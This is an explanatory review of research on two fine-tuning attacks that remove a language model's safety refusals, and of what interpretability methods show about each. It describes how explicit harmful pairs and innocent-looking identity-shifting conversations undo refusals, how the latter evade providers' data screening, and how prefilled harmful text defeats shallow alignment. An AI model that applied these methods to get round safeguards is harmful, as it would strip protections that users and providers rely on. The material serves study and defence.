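# No Two Devils Alike: How Two Fine-Tuning Attacks Break Safety Training in Different Ways

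## The two attacks and the question the study asked

A fine-tuning attack removes a language model's safety behaviour by training the model a little further. The altered model then answers requests it used to refuse, even when the attacker words them plainly. Researchers described two such attacks in 2023, one using openly harmful training examples and the other using examples that look innocent. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares what the two attacks do inside a single model and concludes that they break its refusals in different ways.

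### Safety training, fine-tuning and who has to worry

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. Developers first fit the weights to an enormous body of writing, which produces a model that will continue almost any text, including instructions for a crime. They then train it on examples of good answers and on human ratings of its own answers, until it follows ordinary instructions and declines harmful ones. The aligned model is the model after this safety training and before any attack.

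Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a customer's own purposes. The customer supplies examples, each pairing a request with the desired answer, and training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with fifty. A law firm might use them to teach a model its house style, but the same procedure can teach a model to help with fraud if the examples show that pattern.

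Some companies keep the weights on their own machines and sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads data, the company trains the model, and the customer uses the result over the internet. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. OpenAI is now closing the service. Under its published timeline, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers can start no new training from January 6, 2027. Other companies still sell fine-tuning. Microsoft promoted its own service in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), and the start-up Thinking Machines opened its Tinker service to everyone in December 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

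A fine-tuning provider runs the altered model on its own hardware. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defending such services, assigns the provider full responsibility for safety, along with possible legal liability. The provider can inspect the training data. Microsoft's documentation describes an automatic screen that stops a training job when the uploaded examples contain too much harmful content, and a further test of the finished model before anyone can deploy it. The data screen has some chance of catching openly harmful examples but very little chance of catching innocent-looking ones, so a provider has to consider both attacks.

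A company that releases its weights for download cannot inspect the data people use to fine-tune its model. Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model this way on December 1, partly so that customers could customise it with their own data, which Amazon will not see. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that people have already tuned thousands of downloadable text models for this purpose. The developer also cannot take a release back, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Because nobody inspects the training examples, it hardly matters whether they look innocent. The attacker can use whichever method works, so a model hardened against one of the two attacks is still open to the other.

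### Ten examples

Both attacks come from *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid service, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model whose weights Meta had released.

The first attack, which Leong and colleagues call the explicit harmful attack (EHA), fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with answers that fulfil them. Ten pairs were enough to overcome safety training that had used thousands or millions of data points. The fine-tuning cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five weight updates on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attacked models also complied with test requests that did not overlap with the training requests, so they had done more than memorise the ten answers.

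Qi and colleagues designed the second attack, the identity-shifting attack (ISA), to get past a provider's screening. Its ten handwritten conversations contain nothing harmful. In some, the model repeats that it is now a different, wholly obedient assistant, and in others it carries out harmless requests after a fixed, agreeable opening. Every example includes a standing instruction that announces the new identity. This instruction did not work without fine-tuning and often made the models refuse, so the damage comes from the training.

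To measure the damage, Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, scored every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request).

| Attack (ten examples) | Model | Average score, before and after | Answers with the top score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
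| Explicit harmful | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.13 → 4.75 | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| Explicit harmful | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.06 → 3.58 | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Identity-shifting | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 → 4.67 | 0% → 87.3% |
| Identity-shifting | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.02 → 4.27 | 0% → 72.1% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because Qi and colleagues ran the explicit attack for five passes over the data, while the identity-shifting figures come from the most damaging of several training lengths (ten passes for GPT-3.5 Turbo, five for Llama-2-7B-Chat). Still, the innocent-looking data did more harm on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where both attacks used ten examples and five passes. The explicit attack caught up with a hundred harmful examples, which raised the same model's score to 4.54.

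OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests in the larger training set, and the checks OpenAI ran on fine-tuning data at the time flagged none of the examples. The GPT-4 judge flagged all 100, so better screening was possible even in 2023. But none of the tools, including the GPT-4 judge, flagged the identity-shifting data.

### Equally harmful, but alike inside?

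Qi and colleagues measured what the attacked models wrote, but two models can write equally harmful answers for different reasons. One might no longer be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, while another might still detect the harm and comply anyway. Leong and colleagues asked which explanation fits each attack or, in their words, whether the mechanisms of the two attacks "exhibit strong similarities".

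The answer matters to defenders. One repair might work against both attacks if they do the same thing to the model, but if they don't, a repair aimed at the first may not stop the second. Leong and colleagues ended by calling for varied defences.

The question needs some vocabulary for what goes on between a request and an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through 32 layers, numbered here from 0 to 31. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. A layer never overwrites it. Each layer reads the stream, computes two contributions and adds them on:

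$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention block, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the end of a request can contain information about a word near the beginning. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately.

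After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, the program uses these to pick a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can calculate how much any one block raised or lowered a given token's logit. They can also read the stream halfway through, for example at layer 14, and check what information it already contains.

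### Three stages of a refusal

Leong and colleagues divide a refusal into three stages: recognising the harmful request, beginning a refusal, and completing it without harmful content.

Suppose someone asks an aligned model for a message that will trick pensioners into giving up their bank passwords. In the first stage, as the model's layers process the request, the vectors at its telling words come to carry features that mark it as harmful. Attention brings this information to the end of the request, where later layers turn it into a signal to refuse. In the second stage, the signal raises the logits of tokens that typically open a refusal, so "Sorry" becomes more likely than "Sure". In the third stage, which covers the rest of the response, the model gives a reason for refusing, perhaps offers to help warn pensioners about such messages, and never drifts into writing the fraudulent one.

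The study treats the first few words of an answer as a separate stage because earlier work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, had found that changing those words is an especially effective method. The other two stages are what comes before those words and what comes after them.

The researchers devised the three-stage scheme themselves; they did not find three separate parts in the model. The first stage covers both noticing the harm and converting what the model has noticed into a signal to refuse, so "the attack impairs recognition" can mean either that the model fails to notice the harm or that it notices but fails to produce the signal.

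An attack could cause a failure at any of these points. The model might fail to detect that the pensioners' message is a fraud, detect the fraud but open with "Sure" anyway, or open with an apology and then still write the message. The judge could give all three responses the same score of 5.

### How the comparison works

Leong and colleagues ran both attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they chose for its unusually thorough safety training. For the identity-shifting attack, they used the ten conversations that Qi and colleagues had published. Qi and colleagues had withheld their harmful pairs on ethical grounds, so Leong and colleagues assembled ten new ones for the other attack and checked by hand that each answer complied with its request.

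No Two Devils Alike used GPT-4 to score the attacked models' answers to the 330 requests from the earlier paper, on the same five-point scale. The average score rose from nearly 1 to about 4.5 under both attacks, and about 75% of the answers received the top score. The explicit attack scored higher than the original version, which averaged 3.58 on this model with the same number of examples. The new training pairs may explain the difference, but the two teams also generated the test answers with different settings.

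Leong and colleagues compared checkpoints, the intermediate versions a model passes through during training. They picked a few whose harmfulness scores were closest across the two attacks, and the whole comparison depends on this choice. If one model had scored 3 and the other 4.5, any internal difference might show only that one attack had produced more of the same change. Matching the scores makes that explanation much weaker, so an internal difference suggests that the attacks work in different ways. The explanation remains possible because the scores measure only outputs, on a scale that stops at 5, and two models with the same score may have moved very different distances from the aligned model.

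Each attack trains the model under its own standing instructions, which could also have confused the comparison. Leong and colleagues tested the attacked models without these instructions and found that harmfulness barely changed, so they left the instructions out of most of the later analysis. The models then receive identical input, so any differences inside them must come from the weights.

The 330 requests suited the judge better than they suited this kind of analysis. Many run to several sentences with mixed intentions, which makes it hard to say where in the text the harm sits. Leong and colleagues therefore put together three other sets:

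- *Hex-phi-new* has 110 harmful requests, written by hand to be short and clear, with an equal number of harmless ones from a public collection.
- *Hex-phi-attr* has 55 more harmful requests, each with a harmless twin that differs in as few words as possible. If the model treats the twins differently, those few words are the reason.
- The *wild* set has 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, again with harmless companions. Since other people wrote these requests, the set is a check on whether a result holds beyond the team's own phrasing.

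Leong and colleagues acknowledge three limits. They studied one model, which restricts how far the results carry over to others, though they expect the methods to transfer. They covered two attacks, which they regard as representative but not exhaustive. They examined whole attention and MLP blocks, but not the individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block.

Leong and colleagues did not examine whether the accidental damage caused by fine-tuning on ordinary, well-meant data resembles either of the deliberate attacks inside the model. Qi and colleagues had already found such damage in their models. After one pass over a popular set of everyday instructions, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers given the highest harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Leong and colleagues also had only one set of ten examples for each attack, so some of the differences between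 the two models could come from those particular examples and not from the type of attack.

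## Does the attacked model still recognise a harmful request?

Leong and colleagues first traced how information about harmful words travels through the aligned model, then checked whether it still arrives after each attack.

### The path of a harmful word

Activation patching tests which of a model's internal vectors cause a behaviour. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, saves a vector from the first run and inserts it at the same place in the second. The later layers then compute from the altered vector. If the second run now produces the same behaviour as the first, the inserted vector carried the information that caused the two runs to differ.

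Suppose one request asks for a message that tricks pensioners into sharing their passwords, and a harmless counterpart asks for a message that stops pensioners from sharing them. The aligned model refuses the first and answers the second. For each of the 55 pairs in *Hex-phi-attr*, Leong and colleagues copied one vector at a time from the harmful run into the harmless run, covering every layer and token position, and measured the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure". They scored each of these patches by how far it raised the logit of "Sorry". A score of 1 means the logit reached its level on the harmful request.

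The twins differ in only a few words, so in the earliest layers the difference between them appears at those words. At about layer 10 it reaches the start of the closing template, a fixed marker that Llama-2-7B-Chat's format puts after every request. By about layer 14 it has reached the end of the marker and the last token of the prompt. Because the marker's text never changes, any information there about harm must have come from the request, through attention. Later layers turn that information into a signal to refuse.

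This evidence is causal, because the patch itself brings the refusal back, but it is about the aligned model. For the attacked models, Leong and colleagues switched to a method that reads the vectors without changing them.

### An old probe on the attacked models

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal vectors. Leong and colleagues built one for each layer $\ell$ of the aligned model by subtracting one average from another:

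$$d^{\ell} = \bar{x}^{\ell}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}^{\ell}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $\bar{x}^{\ell}_{\text{harmful}}$ is the average vector at the last token of the prompt over a set of harmful requests, and $\bar{x}^{\ell}_{\text{harmless}}$ is the same average for harmless ones. The difference $d^{\ell}$ points from the harmless cluster to the harmful one. To classify a new request, the probe takes the dot product of the request's vector with $d^{\ell}$ and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. A positive dot product gives a score above one half.

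They used half of *Hex-phi-new* and its harmless counterparts to find the directions, then tested the probes on the other half and on the *wild* set, measuring AUC and F1. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. F1 measures how well the probe classifies requests as harmful or harmless, and it falls when the probe misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones.

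Leong and colleagues then applied the aligned model's probes, unchanged, to the two attacked models. In the aligned model, the probes separated the two kinds of request well from about layer 14 to the end, which agrees with the patching result. After the explicit harmful attack (EHA), the probes still worked in the middle layers, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond layer 19. After the identity-shifting attack (ISA), accuracy stayed close to the aligned model's throughout. They concluded that EHA disrupts the transmission of the harm signal in the upper layers and that ISA does not.

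They also measured how far each attack had moved the vectors, using the straight-line distance between the attacked model's vector and the aligned model's for every request and layer. EHA moved the vectors for harmful requests much further than those for harmless ones. ISA moved both by about the same amount, roughly as far as EHA moved the vectors for harmless requests. From this they inferred that ISA shifts the vectors at right angles to the direction of harmfulness.

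### Why an old probe can fail

A toy model with two-dimensional vectors shows how the drop beyond layer 19 can occur even if the attacked model still recognises harm.

Let the harmful requests cluster tightly around the point (1, 0) and the harmless ones around (−1, 0). The probe's direction is the first point minus the second, (2, 0), so its raw score is twice the first coordinate. The table shows how several possible attacks would affect that score.

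| What the attack does | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Old probe's raw scores | Could a new probe separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2 and −2 | Yes |
| Turns both means by 90° | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0 and 0 | Yes |
| Shifts both by (0, 3) | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | 2 and −2 | Yes |
| Shifts both by (3, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 8 and 4 | Yes |
| Merges the clusters | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | No |

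The old probe gives the same result after the quarter turn as after the merger. But the turn loses no information, since a new probe with direction (0, 2) separates the turned clusters perfectly. So when the old probe fails, we know that something changed along its direction, but we need a new probe, trained on the attacked model, to find out whether the information is gone. If the old probe still works, as it did after ISA, the distinction must still be there in roughly its old form.

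After the shift by (3, 0), harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, so AUC is perfect. But both scores are positive, so a cut-off at zero would label everything harmful. The probe used by Leong and colleagues has no offset term to correct for this. Such a shift could therefore lower F1 but not AUC, and their discussion of the drop does not separate the two measures.

Smaller turns have little effect on a probe's performance. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, before any chat training, and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, yet AUC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.027. In the toy model, a 35° turn would reduce the old probe's gap in scores to 82% of its original size.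 The later versions came from ordinary training, not attacks, but the results suggest that a sharp fall in performance requires a larger turn or another kind of change.

### Fresh probes after harmful fine-tuning

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the fresh-probe test in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. They fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which specialises in programming, and two general models from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained separate probes at each layer of the aligned and attacked versions of each model, again at the last token of the prompt, to tell 300 harmful requests from 300 benign ones in a cybersecurity benchmark. They tested the probes only on requests held out from training.

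The curves before and after the attack nearly overlapped. In the late layers, AUC stayed above 0.97 for all three models, so a simple classifier could still identify which requests were harmful. Yet the models gave harmful answers to 98.48%, 96.97% and 97.47% of harmful test requests.

That is good evidence against the idea that harmful fine-tuning erases the distinction. It doesn't show what happened in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a different model that was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, not 300. Tian and colleagues also point out that a newly trained probe shows only that the information can be decoded. The original safety mechanism may still have changed.

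If a probe can still detect harmful requests after an attack, that may mostly reflect what the model learned before safety training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained new probes on three base models that had never had safety training, and their AUC ranged from 0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976 in the aligned versions. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) also reports that harmfulness is decodable in base models, and it treats decodability and support for refusal as distinct quantities. Pretraining is apparently enough for a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even if it hasn't learned to refuse any of them.

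Another worry is that Leong and colleagues' main probes may have detected topic and wording as well as harm. The harmless requests for those probes came from a cleaned version of Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier using only word counts could tell Alpaca's instructions from the harmful requests in AdvBench, a public benchmark, with an AUC of 0.992. Leong and colleagues' 55 pairs of nearly identical harmful and harmless requests would have made a harder test, but they used those for patching. Tsatsos trained probes on safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, and the probes still flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding but benign prompts in a second test set.

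### The old-probe test, repeated

Lee and colleagues also nearly repeated the original experiment. They trained probes on six aligned models and applied them unchanged after fine-tuning the models on harmful pairs. They drew the harmful and harmless requests from the same dataset to make them harder to tell apart by word counts, which alone reached an AUC of about 0.84. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes kept an AUC between 0.892 and 0.997 after attacks with 5 to 100 examples. Across all six models, the AUC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 after 100 examples.

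The yes-or-no verdicts did much worse. With the original cut-off, accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, where guessing would give 50%. The more the scores had shifted as a group, the lower the accuracy was. These real models show the same pattern as the (3, 0) row of the table.

The AUC figures are slightly too high because they come from the same requests used to fit the probes. With separate requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUC was 0.824 to 0.942, and word counts alone reached 0.813. Even so, the old direction mostly kept its ranking of the requests, including at layers 19 and 24, where Leong and colleagues' result suggests it would do worse. The discrepancy might come from the choice of model, the type of probe or the way fine-tuning updated the weights. Much of the original drop may also have been a shift in the scores rather than a change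 in ranking.

A patching experiment by Lee and colleagues gives some evidence about where the damage lies. They ran the aligned and attacked models side by side and replaced all the attacked model's vectors at one layer with the aligned model's, both while it read the request and at each step of its answer. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused almost no harmful requests. With the aligned model's vectors inserted at layer 15, it refused 77% to 91% of them, close to the aligned model's rate of 92% to 96%. Inserting vectors from an unrelated benign request had almost no effect.

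The attacked model's upper layers could therefore still produce a refusal when they received the right input. This seems to conflict with the claim that EHA breaks transmission in the upper layers, but both can be true. Lee and colleagues note that changes in the upper layers may have their effect only in combination with altered vectors from lower layers. Also, a probe that starts failing at layer 19 shows where the change becomes detectable, but the cause may be in a lower layer.

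### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

All the probes so far read the last token of the prompt. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give a reason to doubt that harmfulness should be read there. They compared that token with the last token of the user's instruction, just before the closing template, and concentrated on harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

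When the model accepted a harmful request, the request's vector at the end of the instruction was close to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, its vector was closer to those of accepted harmless requests. The first position seems to encode whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues raise the objection that the last token may encode harmfulness after all, and that the model may have misjudged those requests. To test this, they added a question after the request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and pushed the model's vectors along one direction or the other. When the request was harmless, a push along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while a push along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also reported in a talk that the two directions in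 Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, or an angle of about 84°.

The aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, so the older probe, a difference of averages at the last token, mixes harmfulness with the decision to refuse. If the probe mainly picked up the decision, its failure after EHA would mean that the upper layers no longer prepare a refusal, which the model's answers had already shown.

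The result for ISA is harder to explain away. That model also complies with harmful requests, yet the old probe still classifies its vectors correctly right up to the last layers. EHA changes how requests are arranged along the probe's direction and ISA mostly doesn't, so the attacks differ even if "recognition" is the wrong name for what that direction represents.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a fine-tuning attack and found that it barely changed the model's internal representation of harmfulness. They describe the attack as training the model to accept harmful instructions, which matches EHA, and their project page mentions no identity-shifting data.

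Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, looked at the refusal side. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten synthetic harmful examples, about the same dose as the original attack. From the aligned model they had extracted a small set of $k$ directions that mediate refusal, stored as the columns of a matrix $B_0$. As training went on, the part of each harmful request's vector that lay along these directions shrank. They also extracted the directions afresh from later checkpoints, as $B_t$, and measured how far they had moved:

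$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^{\top} B_t \rVert_*$$

The double bars with a star stand for the sum of the matrix's singular values, which here measures how much the two sets overlap. Drift is 0 if both sets span the same space and 1 if they are entirely at right angles. With a single direction, the quarter turn in the toy model would give a drift of 1. Drift rose throughout training, together with the rate of harmful answers.

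Harmful requests activated the old refusal directions less, and those directions also rotated. This fits the view that an old probe at the last token fails because the refusal signal has weakened and moved. It is less informative about whether the model still recognises harmful requests, since a weaker response to them doesn't by itself make them harder to tell from harmless ones.

### Two doubts about the distances

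The distance results raise two more problems. Both are this reference's own analysis and not findings from the papers above.

Equal distances do not show that ISA's shift is orthogonal to harmfulness, because distance does not measure direction. In the toy model, moving both means by (3, 0) gives equal distances, but the shift runs along the harmfulness direction. Moving the harmful mean by (−1, 0) and the harmless one by (1, 0) also gives equal distances, but it merges the clusters completely.

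The old probe's success after ISA rules out the merger, and it makes a large slide unlikely if F1 held up as well as AUC. The direct test would be to measure the angle between $d^{\ell}$ and each request's shift from the aligned model's vector to the attacked model's. Even an angle near 90° would need to be compared with the angle for a random shift. Llama-2-7B-Chat's vectors have 4,096 entries, and a random direction in that many dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any fixed one, which is an angle of roughly 89°. A near-90° angle would therefore be weak evidence that ISA specifically avoids the harm signal.

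The other doubt is that fine-tuning may simply move a model's vectors most for inputs that resemble its training data. EHA trained on ten harmful requests from AdvBench, and it moved the vectors of harmful requests furthest. ISA's ten conversations don't closely resemble either test group, which could explain why it moved the vectors of both groups about equally.

A control could separate these explanations by fine-tuning the aligned model on the same ten harmful requests, paired with harmless but unfamiliar answers, such as a count of the words in the request. Ordinary refusals would work poorly here because the model already gives them, so training on them would hardly change it. The control should move harmless requests about as far as EHA did, so that the overall size of the change is similar. If harmful requests again moved much further than harmless ones, the topic of the data would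 be enough to explain the gap; otherwise, the gap would have more to do with learning to comply.

A result from Tian and colleagues bears indirectly on this question. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct separately on three sets of 300 harmful examples, two about code and one general, and tested it on harmful code requests. The general set produced the highest attack success rates on all three benchmarks (98.48%, 91.63% and 97.19%), so the loss of refusals clearly spreads beyond the subject of the training data. Finding out whether the shift in the vectors spreads too would require a distance measurement on each of those models.

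## How the refusal fails: the first words and what follows them

An attacked model may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and then fail to refuse, either when it picks its first word or when it continues from there. Leong and colleagues tested these two steps separately and found that each attack damaged both.

### The first word

*No Two Devils Alike* first examines the logits for the first token of the answer. For each harmful request in *Hex-phi-new* and the *wild* set, it records the 30 highest-scoring first tokens in the aligned model and in the attacked one, then keeps the 30 that came up most often. It averages how far each token's logit moved. A token counts as suppressed if its logit fell by more than 1 and as boosted if it rose by more than 1.

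| First token | Change under EHA | Change under ISA |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | −14.9 | −6.6 |
| "Sorry" | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| "Unfortunately" | −7.2 | −2.7 |
| Average of the suppressed tokens | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| "Here" | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Average of the boosted tokens | +4.1 | +3.9 |

The suppressed tokens are mostly refusal openings, and EHA pushes them down almost twice as far as ISA does. The most important of these tokens is probably "I", even though it can open many kinds of sentence. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat begins its response to 96.1% of the 330 standard harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

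Only the differences between logits affect behaviour, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Twice the suppression therefore does not mean twice the effect. "Sorry" loses 14.0 points relative to "Here" under EHA and 9.6 under ISA. Each point lost divides the odds of "Sorry" over "Here" by about 2.72, so the odds shrink by a factor of about 1.2 million under EHA and 15,000 under ISA. Either shift is enough to overturn a very strong preference for refusing, which is consistent with the two models' similar harmfulness scores.

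The boosted tokens seem to reflect the training data. EHA boosts "1" the most (+12.9) and also raises "Below" and "First", which is consistent with answers laid out as numbered steps. ISA boosts "Ful" (+9.1) and "Of" (+8.6), which fit the fixed, agreeable opening in its conversations. Some of the difference between the attacks may therefore be a difference in writing style.

Five models newer than Llama 2 also lose their refusal openings after harmful fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues added up the probabilities of 22 common refusal openings in each model. The total ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 before the fine-tuning and from 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards. They did not test identity-shifting data.

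### Which blocks move the scores

To find out which parts of the model produce these shifts, Leong and colleagues used the logit lens. This technique applies the model's final scoring step to a vector from inside the model, as if that vector were the finished product. It splits a token's logit, roughly, into one term for each block:

$$z[v] \approx w_v \cdot x^{-1} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{31}\left(w_v \cdot a^{\ell} + w_v \cdot m^{\ell}\right)$$

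Here $z[v]$ is the logit of token $v$, $w_v$ is the list of weights that score it, $x^{-1}$ is the starting vector, and $a^{\ell}$ and $m^{\ell}$ are the attention and MLP contributions, all at the last position of the prompt. If one block's term for "Sorry" was 2 before the attack and −1 after it, that block directly accounts for 3 points of the fall in the logit of "Sorry".

In both attacked models, the last layer's MLP contributes most to the shift, mainly by promoting the boosted tokens. Attention after layer 23 also promotes them. The attacks differ in the MLPs before the last layer. EHA weakens the refusal tokens through the MLPs at about layers 18 to 23, while ISA has no significant effect on those tokens through the MLPs. The old harmfulness probe also fails after layer 19 under EHA. Leong and colleagues infer that both results occur because EHA interrupts the refusal signal by reducing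 what these MLPs contribute to refusal words.

EHA seems both to weaken the refusal and to strengthen compliance, whereas ISA mostly outweighs a refusal signal that is still there. This doesn't explain why refusal tokens also lose 3.9 points on average under ISA. If the MLPs are not responsible, the loss must come from attention or from the normalisation step that rescales the vector before scoring.

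The sum above leaves out that normalisation step, which Leong and colleagues' formula for the lens applies to each block's output separately before scoring it. A weak contribution and a strong one therefore get the same score if they point the same way. The readings show which tokens a block promotes better than they show how much the block matters, and they need not add up to the total shift.

A larger problem is that the logit lens measures only direct effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, defines a component's direct effect as the change in the output when that component changes and all the others stay fixed. The total effect also includes the indirect effect of later components responding to the change. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the logit lens cannot capture this indirect effect, which can be measured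 only with an intervention such as patching.

A component's direct and total effects can differ in practice. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compared them for 45 components of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and one attention head had a large total effect that came mostly through later heads.

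As with the failing probe, the cause may lie in a lower layer. If EHA changed the information that reaches layers 18 to 23, the MLPs there would produce less refusal even if their own weights had hardly changed, and the lens would still show the loss at those MLPs. Lee and colleagues' patching result makes this a real possibility. A direct test on Llama 2 would be to copy the aligned model's MLP outputs at layers 18 to 23 into each attacked model. If the account is right, refusals should return after EHA but not after ISA.

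Tian and colleagues report one causal test of the upper layers. In the aligned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, they shifted the vectors at layer 27 to make refusal openings less likely. The attack success rate on 30 requests rose from about 10% to 63%. Suppressing the first words through a change in a late layer can evidently break refusals by itself, but this doesn't show that either fine-tuning attack works that way.

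### Starting the refusal for the model

A model might stop opening with an apology but still be able to continue one. To test this, Leong and colleagues sampled five refusals per request from the aligned model, cut them to various lengths and had the attacked models continue them. They used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to check whether the completed answers contained unsafe content.

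They report a normalised unsafe rate (NUR), which compares each attacked model with itself:

$$\text{NUR} = \frac{\text{unsafe answers with a refusal prefix}}{\text{unsafe answers without one}}$$

If a model gives 90 unsafe answers without a prefix and 45 with one, its NUR is 0.5. An NUR of 0 means the prefix prevents every unsafe answer, and an NUR of 1 means it doesn't change the number of unsafe answers.

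Even with prefixes of up to 50 tokens, long enough for an apology and the start of a reason, the NUR stayed around 50%. It was generally higher for ISA than for EHA. Adding Llama 2's default safety instructions helped only a little.

According to the paper's introduction, ISA models "almost always" go on to produce harmful content whatever the refusal prefix. This is a stronger claim than the rate of about 50% with a long prefix supports. That rate is still a serious failure, but it means that the long prefix prevented roughly half of the unsafe answers.

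### Why models usually finish a refusal

That failure is surprising, because finishing a refusal ought to be easy. Text that begins by refusing rarely goes on to comply, and a model can learn that from ordinary writing. Qi and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When they started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure dropped to 2.1%, and four other short openings reduced it to between 5.4% and 16.4%. With the same apology, the figure for the base version of Gemma-7B, a Google model, fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

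Qi and colleagues argue that safety training takes advantage of this, since a base model that will finish any refusal only has to be trained to start one. They call the result shallow safety alignment, meaning that training mainly changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer. As evidence, they measured how much the aligned model's predictions differed from the base model's at each token of harmful answers to the 330 requests. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and found that it was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

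The way training works helps to explain this. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives it. A token at 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, while a token at 0.99 gets 0.01. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove that if the base model is nearly certain how a refusal continues, the training signal fades after the opening. Real models are less certain than the theorem assumes. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the exact next word rises sharply after the first few positions but levels off at around 0.5. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to a weak training signal at later positions, which leaves some of the base model's preferences in place.

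Models newer than Llama 2 also have shallow alignment. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started models' answers with harmful text and found that 25 tokens of it cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, even in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) also describes current models' alignment as shallow.

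Harmful fine-tuning also has its largest effect at the start of the answer. When Qi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six weight updates. The model's predictions for the first few tokens changed much more than its predictions for later ones.

The attacks may do more than undo those few tokens, because the attacked models may hold to a refusal less well than the base model, which never had safety training. Given the opening of a refusal, the base Llama-2-7B usually finishes it, with an NUR between 0.03 and 0.24 depending on the opening. Leong and colleagues' attacked models score about 0.5. One possible reason is that both attacks train the model to fulfil requests, whereas the base model only continues text.

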